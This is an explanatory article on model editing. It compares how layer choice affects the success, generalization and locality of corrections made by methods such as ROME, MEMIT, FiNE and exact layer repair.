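# Which layers of a neural network to edit to correct a single prediction

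## What it means to correct one prediction by changing one layer

Model editing means altering a trained neural network so that it gives a different output for a chosen input while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. Training sets these weights. Trained networks still make errors. For example, an image classifier mistakes a volleyball for a basketball, or a language model from 2019 still names Theresa May as the British prime minister. Retraining the whole network takes far too much computation to be worthwhile for a single error.

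One way to correct a single prediction is to fine-tune the network, which here means continuing its training on only the example it got wrong. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that this tends to overfit. The network gives the new answer to the exact input, but it misses a rewording of the same question, or its answers to unrelated questions change as well. Many editing methods therefore change only one layer, or a short run of neighbouring layers, and leave all other weights alone. The layer they change is called the edit layer, and researchers disagree about how to choose it.

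*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to computer vision, where David Bau and colleagues treated one intermediate layer of an image-generating network as a memory they could rewrite. Most later work concerns language models.

### The stages of a network

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, a design from language processing. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer can also classify images very well if it receives each image as a sequence of small patches. Their design, the vision transformer, is a convenient first example.

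The encoder turns the raw input into internal features. In a vision transformer, it cuts the image into equal patches and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). An additional vector, the class token, is processed with the patches and ends up holding a summary of the image. The vectors then go through a stack of transformer layers. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with twelve of these layers for most of its experiments. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward layer. The attention block moves information between positions by adding to each vector a weighted sum of vectors computed from the others. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.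 After the last transformer layer, the classifier head, a single linear layer, turns the final features into one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score, such as "volleyball" or "basketball".

Terminology varies. Yang and colleagues call the attention and feed-forward parts together an "attention block", and some authors use "encoder" for everything below the head.

A language model has the same stages under slightly different names. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Its input is text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" should lead it to predict "Seattle". The encoder here is little more than a lookup table: each token has its vector, to which the model adds a second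 vector for the token's position. From there on, each layer adds two terms to the vector at every position:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the attention block, and m(l) is that of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This output layer works like a classifier head, with tokens as the classes. In GPT-2 XL, a position cannot attend to later positions, whereas in a vision transformer every patch can attend to every other.

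Wang and colleagues describe attention as gathering information from elsewhere in the input, and the feed-forward layer as adding information from its own weights. The equation alone does not establish this division, since attention blocks have weights too, but the description explains why so many editors change the feed-forward layers first. Yang and colleagues remark that the head holds only a small fraction of the weights and that editors generally leave it frozen.

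The equation shows why the position of an edit might matter. A change to layer 10 of GPT-2 XL alters the input to the 38 layers above it, each of which may amplify or damp the change. A change to the output layer affects the scores directly.

### The editing problem and its three measures

Write f for the network before any edit. For each error i there is an input xᵢ, to which f gives the wrong output, and a wanted output yᵢ. Write fᵢ for the network after the edit that corrects this one error. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide all possible inputs into those that lie within the scope of the edit and those that lie outside it. The scope includes xᵢ and whatever should share its correction. An ideal edit then satisfies two conditions:

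fᵢ(x) = yᵢ for every x in scope

fᵢ(x) = f(x) for every x out of scope

Restricting the edit to one layer adds a third: f and fᵢ may differ only in the weights of that layer.

Researchers can't check these conditions on all inputs, so they use samples. Yao and colleagues describe the usual routine for single-example editing, which is to make one edit, measure the result, and restore the original weights before moving on to the next error. This produces three averages. In the formulas, n is the number of errors in the test, 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, Nᵢ is a set of inputs related to xᵢ with their proper outputs, and Oᵢ is a set of unrelated inputs.

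Success = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ fᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

Generalization = (1/n) Σᵢ (average over (x, y) in Nᵢ of 1[ fᵢ(x) = y ])

Locality = (1/n) Σᵢ (average over x in Oᵢ of 1[ fᵢ(x) = f(x) ])

For the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", Mitchell and colleagues give "Who is the UK PM?" as a related input and a question about the footballer Messi's team as an unrelated one. For images, Yang and colleagues collected a vision transformer's mistakes in 18 groups, such as volleyballs mistaken for basketballs. They correct the prediction for one image in a group and test the edited network on the others. In both cases, people decide which inputs the correction should cover, and reasonable people could decide differently. For example, a new president also changes the answer to who the president's spouse is. Yao and colleagues measure such consequences separately as "portability" and use "generalization"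 only for rewordings.

The three measures have many names. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), which compares edit layers in three language models, uses its own names for them.

| Study | Success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | reliability | generalization | locality (elsewhere "specificity") |
| Yang and colleagues | success rate | generalization rate | locality rate |
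| Meng and colleagues | efficacy | paraphrase score | specificity, neighborhood score |
| Datta and colleagues | rewrite accuracy | rephrase accuracy | locality |
| Mitchell and colleagues | reliability | generality | locality, drawdown |

Mitchell and colleagues combine their first two measures into a single "edit success" score, so a high score partly reflects generalization. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs the edit was not meant to correct.

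Papers that use the same name for a measure may still calculate it differently. Datta and colleagues supply the correct beginning of the target answer at each step and count the share of tokens the network predicts correctly, so an answer with half its tokens right scores one half. On one of their benchmarks, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if some other word is more probable than both. For locality, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) uses a top-five hit rate, which is more lenient than an exact match. Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter measure, how far the whole probability distribution has shifted, which detects changes even when the top answer stays the same.

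Papers also differ in what they compare the edited network's output with. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a method for long sequences of edits, uses the formula above and compares it with the original network's output. The locality rate of Yang and colleagues compares it with the image's label. If the network was wrong about an unrelated image and gives the same wrong answer after the edit, the image counts as a success under *HoReN*'s measure and a failure under Yang and colleagues' measure. It is therefore safer to rank layers using percentages from one paper than from different papers.

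Locality is the most delicate of the three because it depends so heavily on which unrelated inputs the researchers pick. Meng and colleagues tested fine-tuning of a single layer of GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time, on two benchmarks. On the first, which draws unrelated facts at random, accuracy was 24.2% before editing and 23.2% after. On the second, they inserted false facts and asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer remains true. The share of cases in which the model still preferred the true answer to the inserted one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two scores measure different things, but that probably doesn't explain why one fell by one point and the other by nearly 38. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with images. Most pictures in the standard ImageNet validation set are easy and lie far from the boundary between two classes, so a harmful edit leaves their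 predicted labels unchanged. They therefore assembled 2,071 images close to a boundary. Even a harder test like this covers only the kind of input it samples, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) adds separate tests of general abilities such as open-domain question answering.

Success is fairly easy to achieve. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues tried corrected the chosen image nearly 100% of the time, but achieving generalization and locality together was harder. In an extreme case, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and measured 100% success, 96.6% generalization and a neighborhood score of 10.3%. The plain average of these figures is 69%, but they report the harmonic mean, which is only 25.5% because a single low value pulls it down sharply.

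### The smallest change to one layer

Why should an edit that aims at one input disturb others? The head is the easiest place to see it. Let h be the feature vector of the edited input and v the head's weights for one class, so that the score for this class is v·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. The editor wants to raise the score by d and to change v as little as possible. Call the change Δv. It must satisfy

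Δv·h = d

Many vectors do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product Δv·h can never exceed |Δv||h|, so Δv must have a length of at least d/|h|. It has exactly that length only if it points in the same direction as h. The smallest change is therefore

Δv = d·h / |h|²

Now take any other input, with features h′. Nobody meant to change its score, but the head has changed, and the score moves by

Δv·h′ = d·(h·h′) / |h|²

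The factor h·h′ is the overlap between the two feature vectors. The second input's score doesn't change if the overlap is zero, and changes by the full d if the vectors are identical. The same overlap therefore produces both generalization, when the correction carries over to another photograph of a volleyball, and side effects, when it also changes the score for a photograph of an orange.

For a layer further down, the argument needs one more ingredient. Let u be the vector that the layer receives from the edited input. Let g record how strongly the score responds to small changes in each of the layer's outputs. The gradient of the score with respect to the layer's weights, meaning the direction in which the score rises fastest, is then the table of all products of an entry of g with an entry of u. Mitchell and colleagues build their method on this product form. The smallest change that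 raises the score by d, to a first approximation, is

ΔW = d·g uᵀ / (|g|²|u|²)

and another input, with u′ and g′ in place of u and g, moves by about

d·(u·u′)(g·g′) / (|u|²|g|²)

How much the correction affects another input depends on how similar the vectors are that the layer receives from the two inputs, and on how similarly the two scores depend on the layer's outputs. In a transformer, the layer processes many positions, so the gradient is a sum of products, one for each position, of the layer's input vector and the score's gradient with respect to its output. An ordinary gradient step on this score has the same direction as the smallest change that corrects the prediction, so fine-tuning only this layer affects other inputs according to the same two similarities, at least at first.

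Datta and colleagues derive the general version for any layer, using the training loss on the new answer instead of a class score. The length of the smallest change that lowers the loss by a given amount is that amount divided by the length of the layer's gradient. A layer with a large gradient therefore needs only a small change, which they consider better at preserving unrelated knowledge. That is a plausible rule of thumb, but a very small network is enough to show that it does not hold in general. Practical methods refine the formula, for instance by accounting for which vectors the layer usually receives. This refinement belongs with the case for editing where the information is stored.

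### A worked example with two layers

An example network has two input numbers, two hidden units and one score. The hidden units are h = ReLU(Wx), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of W are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the first unit measures how much the first input number exceeds the second, and the second unit measures the reverse. The head, v = (1, 1), adds the two hidden units to give the score. The network predicts class A if the score is above 2 and class B otherwise.

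Three inputs, e = (2, 1), q = (1, 2) and r = (1, 0), all score 1 and are assigned to class B. Suppose e should be in class A, while q and r are classified correctly. The task is to raise the score of e from 1 to 3, so d = 2, and keep q and r in class B.

We first edit the head. The features of e are (1, 0), with squared length 1, so the smallest change that raises its score to 3 is (2, 0), which makes the new head v = (3, 1). The features of q are (0, 1), which do not overlap with those of e, so its score stays at 1. But r has the same features as e, so its score also rises to 3 and r flips to class A. No change to the head can correct e without also flipping r, because both inputs reach the head as the same vector and any head gives them the same score.

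Next, we reset the head to (1, 1) and edit the hidden layer. The second unit is off for e, so the whole correction must come from the first row, whose output must rise from 1 to 3. The smallest change to the row is 2·(2, 1)/5 = (0.8, 0.4), which makes it (1.8, −0.6). The score of e is again 3. For r, the first unit now gives 1.8, which is also the network's score. For q, the first unit gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and the second still gives 1, for a total of 1.6. Both scores have risen but remain below 2, so both inputs stay in class B.

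A fourth input, t = (2, 3), undercuts the apparent advantage of editing the earlier layer. It too starts with a score of 1 and belongs in class B. Its features are (0, 1), so the head edit does not change its score. But its raw numbers overlap heavily with those of e, so after the hidden-layer edit the first unit gives 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8, the second gives 1, and the score of 2.8 puts t in class A.

| Input | Features before editing | Score before | Score after head edit | Score after hidden-layer edit |
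|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = (2, 1), to be corrected | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| q = (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| r = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 (flips) | 1.8 |
| t = (2, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.8 (flips) |

The hidden-layer edit damages t even though it is smaller than the head edit, with a length of about 0.89 compared with 2. The first-order formula does not predict this damage. The first unit is off for t before the edit, so the formula predicts no change in the output for t, but the edit is large enough to switch the unit on. Gradient-based estimates are reliable for small changes, and correcting a prediction may take a large one.

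A head edit also affects inputs that share late features with e, while an earlier edit affects those that share early features. Which edit does less harm depends on which inputs the network will receive and which of their predictions should change along with e's. If r were a second picture of the same misclassified volleyball, the head edit would have been better because it corrects r as well as e.

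### Four answers

Researchers have proposed four general ways to choose which layer to edit. The first is to find the layer that stores the information behind the wrong output and rewrite that information there. For facts in language models, this has usually been a feed-forward layer near the middle. The second is to edit the last layers, or only the head, where the path from the weights to the output is shortest. The third is to match the layer to the cause of the error, editing near the input if the network fails on an unfamiliar kind of image and near the output if it assigns features to the wrong classes. The fourth is to try edits at many layers on a sample of errors and keep the layer that scores best.

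## The case for editing where the information is stored

Supporters of the "locate-then-edit" approach see a wrong answer as a wrong entry in a memory. If a language model puts the Space Needle in the wrong city, some of its weights link the Space Needle to that city, and the editor should find those weights and change them to link it to the right one. Supporters expect the correction to generalize well, because every rewording of the question draws on the same entry, and to leave other facts alone, because those have their own entries. The founding evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and comes from models that are small by present standards, though editing methods published in 2026 still use the approach's central formula.

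### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the idea of a memory a concrete form. If we leave out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the input vector, f is the function that suppresses negative values, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th rows of the first and second matrices, which each have one row per hidden unit, or neuron. Each kᵢ acts as a key. The more closely x matches it, the larger the coefficient f(x·kᵢ) and the more of the value vᵢ the layer adds to its output. The layer works like a lookup table, except that it returns a weighted sum of many entries instead of a single entry.

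To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer language model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the same word. In layers 10 to 16, they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

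The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues passed each value vector through the model's output layer to find the next word it ranked highest, then compared this with the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still did not predict the word. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its individual values.

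A single key-value pair is therefore unlikely to store a whole fact. Meng and colleagues instead treat the entire vector of coefficients as one key, and the second matrix as the memory that maps this key to a value. Under this interpretation, a fact can involve thousands of neurons and still be stored in one layer.

### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL has 48 feed-forward layers, and the key-value reading alone is not enough to choose which one to edit. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to narrow the choice. It runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

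1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the internal vector at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens (here "The Space Needle") before the first layer. The probability of the right answer usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one chosen layer and position they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The network computes everything after that point as usual.

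The tracing effect of the chosen place is the amount of probability that returns:

tracing effect = P(right answer | noise, clean vector restored) − P(right answer | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle prompt from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one place raised it to 0.401, the tracing effect there would be 0.4. Hase and colleagues also divide the effect by the total loss, here 0.922, so 1 means full recovery.

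Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. On average, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring clean vectors had the largest effect in two regions. One was the last layers at the last position of the prompt, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, before the model has processed the words "is in the city of". Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

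They then measured the contributions of the two kinds of layer separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring the output of one layer did almost nothing. In a further test, they restored a clean vector but held the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it, so the feed-forward layers in between evidently add something that the answer depends on. When they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead, the lower and higher layers did not differ in this way.

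From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. So even for its inventors, tracing identifies a region of the network, and choosing which layer to edit there is partly a matter of convenience.

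Individual prompts vary a good deal around the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last one, and in some prompts no subject token matters much. The larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX show a similar overall pattern, but at different layers and with a more visible role for early attention. The noise must also be strong, because at a third of the usual strength the right answer loses so little probability that there is hardly any to restore.

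### How ROME rewrites one entry

Meng and colleagues based an editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this account. ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, so that W maps the subject's key to a new value.

The editor first computes the key k\*. It runs the model on short texts that each start with a different random opening and end with the subject, then averages the vectors of coefficients at the subject's last token. Averaging over different openings makes the key less dependent on any one context.

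Next comes the value. The editor searches for a vector z that would make the model give the new answer if the layer returned z at the subject's last token. Gradient descent adjusts z and leaves all weights alone. It minimizes

L(z) = average of −log P(new answer | prompt, z) + D(z)

The average runs over versions of the prompt with different random openings. The term D(z) measures how far z shifts the model's predictions after the words "[subject] is a". Its purpose is to keep the model predicting that a tower is a tower after the edit changes its location. The best z becomes the new value v\*.

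Finally, the editor must find a change Δ to W that satisfies

Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*

and disturbs other entries as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. The total squared change in the layer's outputs for these keys is ‖ΔK‖². Minimizing half of this quantity under the constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

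Multiplying by the inverse of C gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes Λ, and the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. The rule comes from David Bau's work on image generators. Meng and colleagues derive it by assuming that, after training, W is the best least-squares match between its keys and values, but minimizing ‖ΔK‖² gives the same formula without that assumption. Meng and colleagues estimate C, the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting the mean), using 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text.

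C is what distinguishes ROME from the smallest possible change to one layer. For any other key k′, the layer's output moves by the fraction

(k′ᵀC⁻¹k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

of the correction v\* − Wk\*. If C were the identity matrix, this would be the plain overlap between the two keys, relative to the squared length of k\*. But suppose that keys have two entries, that k\* = (1, 1), and that ordinary text uses the first entry heavily, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A key (1, 0) then receives about 1% of the correction instead of 50%. A key (0, 1) receives 99% instead of 50%. The method protects inputs that resemble ordinary text and leaves those that share the subject's unusual features more exposed.

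The main test used CounterFact, the benchmark of inserted false facts on which plain fine-tuning badly damaged predictions about neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make 7,500 edits to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, one at a time. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Success | Generalization | Locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
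| The same, with a cap on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

On GPT-J, ROME's harmonic mean was 91.5. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

To check the tracing results, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization and locality both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to where the effect of the feed-forward outputs had peaked in the traces, around layer 17. Meng and colleagues take this match as confirmation that the facts are stored in these layers. Editing late attention rather than the feed-forward layers led the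 model to merely repeat the new answer.

The match holds for averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues later found that the tracing effect for an individual fact does not predict how well an edit at a given layer succeeds. In the original study, Meng and colleagues also chose the layers for their two fine-tuning baselines by trial on 50 facts, and in GPT-2 XL the best were layers 1 and 0, at the very bottom of the network. The facts were presumably stored in the same place whichever editor was used, so the best layer must depend on the editor as well as on where the facts are stored.

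### How MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits accumulates. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that after 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J, only 21.0% of the new answers were still in place and accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%. The paper introduces a successor, MEMIT, that makes many edits in one operation.

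"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" chose which layers to edit by tracing GPT-J with its feed-forward outputs held at corrupted values, as in the earlier study of GPT-2 XL. Holding the outputs fixed made a large difference up to about layer 8 and little beyond it, and the paper edited layers 3 through 8. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so several layers can share one correction.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that should be present at the subject's last token after layer 8. The difference between this vector and the current one is δ. MEMIT then changes layer 3 to supply one sixth of δ, recomputes the internal vectors, changes layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. If every change had exactly its intended effect, each layer would contribute one sixth of δ. The recomputation matters because changing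 layer 3 alters the keys that layers 4 to 8 receive.

Within one layer, the change for a whole batch of facts is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the outputs still missing for them, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys k, multiplied by a weight λ of typically 15,000. For a single fact with key k and missing output r, this simplifies to

Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

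This is ROME's formula with an extra 1 in the denominator, which makes the change slightly too small to produce the full r. A larger λ increases the shortfall but better protects the old entries. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) similarly explains that ROME imposes the new entry as an exact constraint, while MEMIT treats it as one more squared error to minimize.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits, MEMIT reached 96.7% success, 89.7% generalization and 26.6% accuracy on unrelated questions, the last almost unchanged from before editing. Fine-tuning reached 69.6%, 64.8% and 24.1%. This is strong evidence that MEMIT can store many facts at once. We can infer little from it about whether someone correcting one prediction should spread the change over six layers, and later tests of single edits had mixed results.

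### Edits that attach to the subject's name

The most damaging criticism of ROME and MEMIT is that editing one fact about a subject can make the model answer other questions about that subject incorrectly. After an edit that moves the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, a model should still answer that the Games take place every four years. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT often repeat the new answer when asked about a different property of the subject, and in other cases give some other wrong answer. The researchers changed the occupation of the actress Jean Smart, who was born in Seattle, to "cello teacher" in the version of LLaMA-2 with seven billion weights. The model then placed her birth in the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and in Hungary after the MEMIT edit.

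Pan and colleagues measured the percentage of a model's answers about other properties of the edited subject that stayed the same. They made one edit at a time and included their own method, FiNE, in the comparison.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 49.1 | 45.0 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-3 | 41.9 | 39.5 | 90.5 |

Editing six layers with MEMIT worked better than editing one with ROME in GPT-J, but slightly worse in the two LLaMA models, so spreading the change across layers does not reliably solve the problem.

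ROME's formula explains this failure. The editor computes the key at the subject's last token and averages it over random openings, so the key encodes the subject's name and almost nothing about the question. When a prompt begins with the subject, the words that state the question come later, and GPT models cannot use later words when they process the subject. Every question about Jean Smart therefore produces nearly the same key and receives nearly the full correction. Only the layers above the edit can separate her occupation from her birthplace. The term D(z) offers some protection, but only for the phrase "Jean Smart is a".

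CounterFact did not reveal this because its locality test changes the subject and keeps the property. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, it checks the model's answer for the city of the Louvre. The Louvre has a different key, so ROME does well. The first study did show signs of trouble, however. When Meng and colleagues inserted the false fact that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL went on to describe the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They called such cases "essence drift". They also noted that the edits work in only one direction. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", because that prompt starts from a different key.

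In reply, *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies causal tracing to the words that state the property, such as "is located in", and makes a rank-one change to the fifth feed-forward layer with a key that represents the property. This should reverse the earlier problem. If the key carries the property and little about the subject, the correction will also affect other subjects with the same property.

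### FiNE and the single-layer test

Pan and colleagues responded by locating individual neurons instead of layers. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, each token's score is also a sum, if we ignore the rescaling before the output layer. It has one term per neuron, plus terms from attention and from the initial vector at the last position of the prompt. For the token t, the term of neuron i is

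cᵢ = qᵢ · (UV)ₜᵢ

where qᵢ is the neuron's coefficient at the last position of the prompt, V here holds the neurons' value vectors as its columns, and U is the matrix of the output layer. For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the five neurons with the largest terms. It then learns a vector to add to the value of each selected neuron so that the model gives the new answer. In LLaMA-2 this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

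Most of the neurons FiNE selects are in the higher layers, well above those that ROME and MEMIT edit. FiNE and tracing are both presented as ways to find where a fact is stored, and much of the difference in their results probably comes from how they search. FiNE's score counts only what a neuron contributes directly to the output, which favours neurons near the end, and it uses the coefficients at the last position. Tracing is used to find where the model recovers information about the subject, and it also counts effects that pass through later layers.

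Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to one layer of LLaMA-2 at a time. "Aliases" is the share of correct answers when the question uses another name for the subject. "Other properties" is the same measure as in the previous table. "Other valid answers" is the share of cases where the model keeps the remaining answers to a question with several.

| Method | Edit layer | Success | Aliases | Other properties | Other valid answers |
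|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5 | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 | 40.5 |
| FiNE | 5 | 99.0 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 64.1 |
| FiNE | 10 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 67.6 |
| FiNE | 15 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| FiNE | 20 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 68.6 |
| FiNE | 25 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 | 72.9 |
| FiNE | unrestricted | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 |

Success is close to 100% at every layer tested, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. The other measures improve considerably from layer 5 to layer 15, after which the alias score levels off and the score for other properties continues to improve. The first two rows are perhaps the most informative, because both methods edit layer 5. They do about equally well on success and aliases, but FiNE preserves 80.2% of the answers about other properties and ROME preserves 49.1%. Since the layer is the same, this gap must come from how the two methods change it.

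FiNE normally leaves the last three layers unedited. When Pan and colleagues let it edit them in LLaMA-2, the share of preserved answers about other properties fell from 92.6% to 75.5%, and a fluency score that drops when a model repeats itself fell from 548 to 408. Even with those layers left unedited, FiNE's text scored lower on fluency than ROME's in the main comparison, at 542 against 577.

The benchmark behind FiNE's high locality scores also has a gap, which mirrors CounterFact's. Its locality questions almost always keep the subject and change the property, and only 0.9% ask about a different subject. FiNE selects neurons by the old answer. To change an Indian actress's citizenship in LLaMA-2, it edited neurons whose values favour words such as "India" and "Indian", and these neurons may well be active for other Indian citizens too. A test with neighbouring subjects, like the one in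 CounterFact, would show whether the edit also changes the model's answers about them.

### What later editors have kept

Later work has kept the key-value update more consistently than causal tracing. Pan and colleagues list PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, among the methods that still depend on tracing. Some researchers reuse earlier results instead of tracing again. In its MEMIT experiments, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) keeps layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J and takes layers 5 to 10 for LLaMA from earlier probing. Others test the layers directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME at one layer after another in Mamba, a language model without a transformer's attention blocks, partly because the places that tracing identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

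Pan and colleagues removed ROME's localization step to test how much the method depends on it. In LLaMA-2, success fell only from 98.7% to 96.8%, and the share of preserved answers about other properties rose from 49.1% to 62.9%. They conclude that the step is not essential. But the fluency score dropped from 577 to 517, so an uninformed choice of layer does harm the output, even though the success rate hardly changes.

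Some research outside editing still treats feed-forward layers as memories. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this view to study what individual neurons represent. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rank-one update, including the matrix C, to correct image classifiers that respond to hidden triggers or misleading background features. Because these classifiers have no subject tokens to corrupt, the paper can't use token-level tracing and instead chooses the edit layer with a gradient-based score.

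## The case for editing the last layers

Editing near the output doesn't require knowing where the network stores information. The head computes the class scores, so changing it can reorder them regardless of what went wrong in earlier layers. Supporters of late edits add that a correction is easier to compute there, that its effect on other inputs is easier to bound, and that fewer later computations can distort it.

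The clearest advantage is computational. Each score changes in exact proportion to a change in the head's weights. In lower layers, a weight change can also switch hidden units on or off, which spoiled the hidden-layer edit in the two-layer example. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) points out that exact repair of a single inner layer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. For a linear output layer, standard solvers find the smallest repair efficiently.

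The effect of editing the head is also simple to bound. A change Δv to the head's weights for one class moves the score of an input with features h by at most |Δv||h|. If the edit instead changes a lower layer by ΔW, and that layer receives the vector u, its output moves by at most |ΔW||u|. Every later layer can stretch that movement, so the worst-case bound is multiplied by another factor at each one. Ten later layers that can each stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5 multiply the bound by about 58. The actual movement may be far smaller. Such a loose bound can't guarantee that the edit is harmless, but it doesn't show that the edit does harm, so the question needs experiments.

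### An exact repair at any layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to make every layer as computationally convenient to edit as the head. Their "decoupled" network keeps two copies of each layer's weights, one for an activation channel and one for a value channel. The activation channel runs exactly like the original network and determines which hidden units are on. The value channel computes the output using that on-off pattern. For smooth activation functions, the value channel uses the tangent line at the point the activation channel has reached. Before any edit, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

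The editor then changes one layer of the value channel only. Since no unit can switch, the output for any input x is

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

where Δ lists the weight changes and J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. For ordinary networks this formula is a first-order approximation. Here it is exact, however large the change. In the two-layer example, the input t would have kept its score of 1, because the edit could not have turned on the unit that was off for t.

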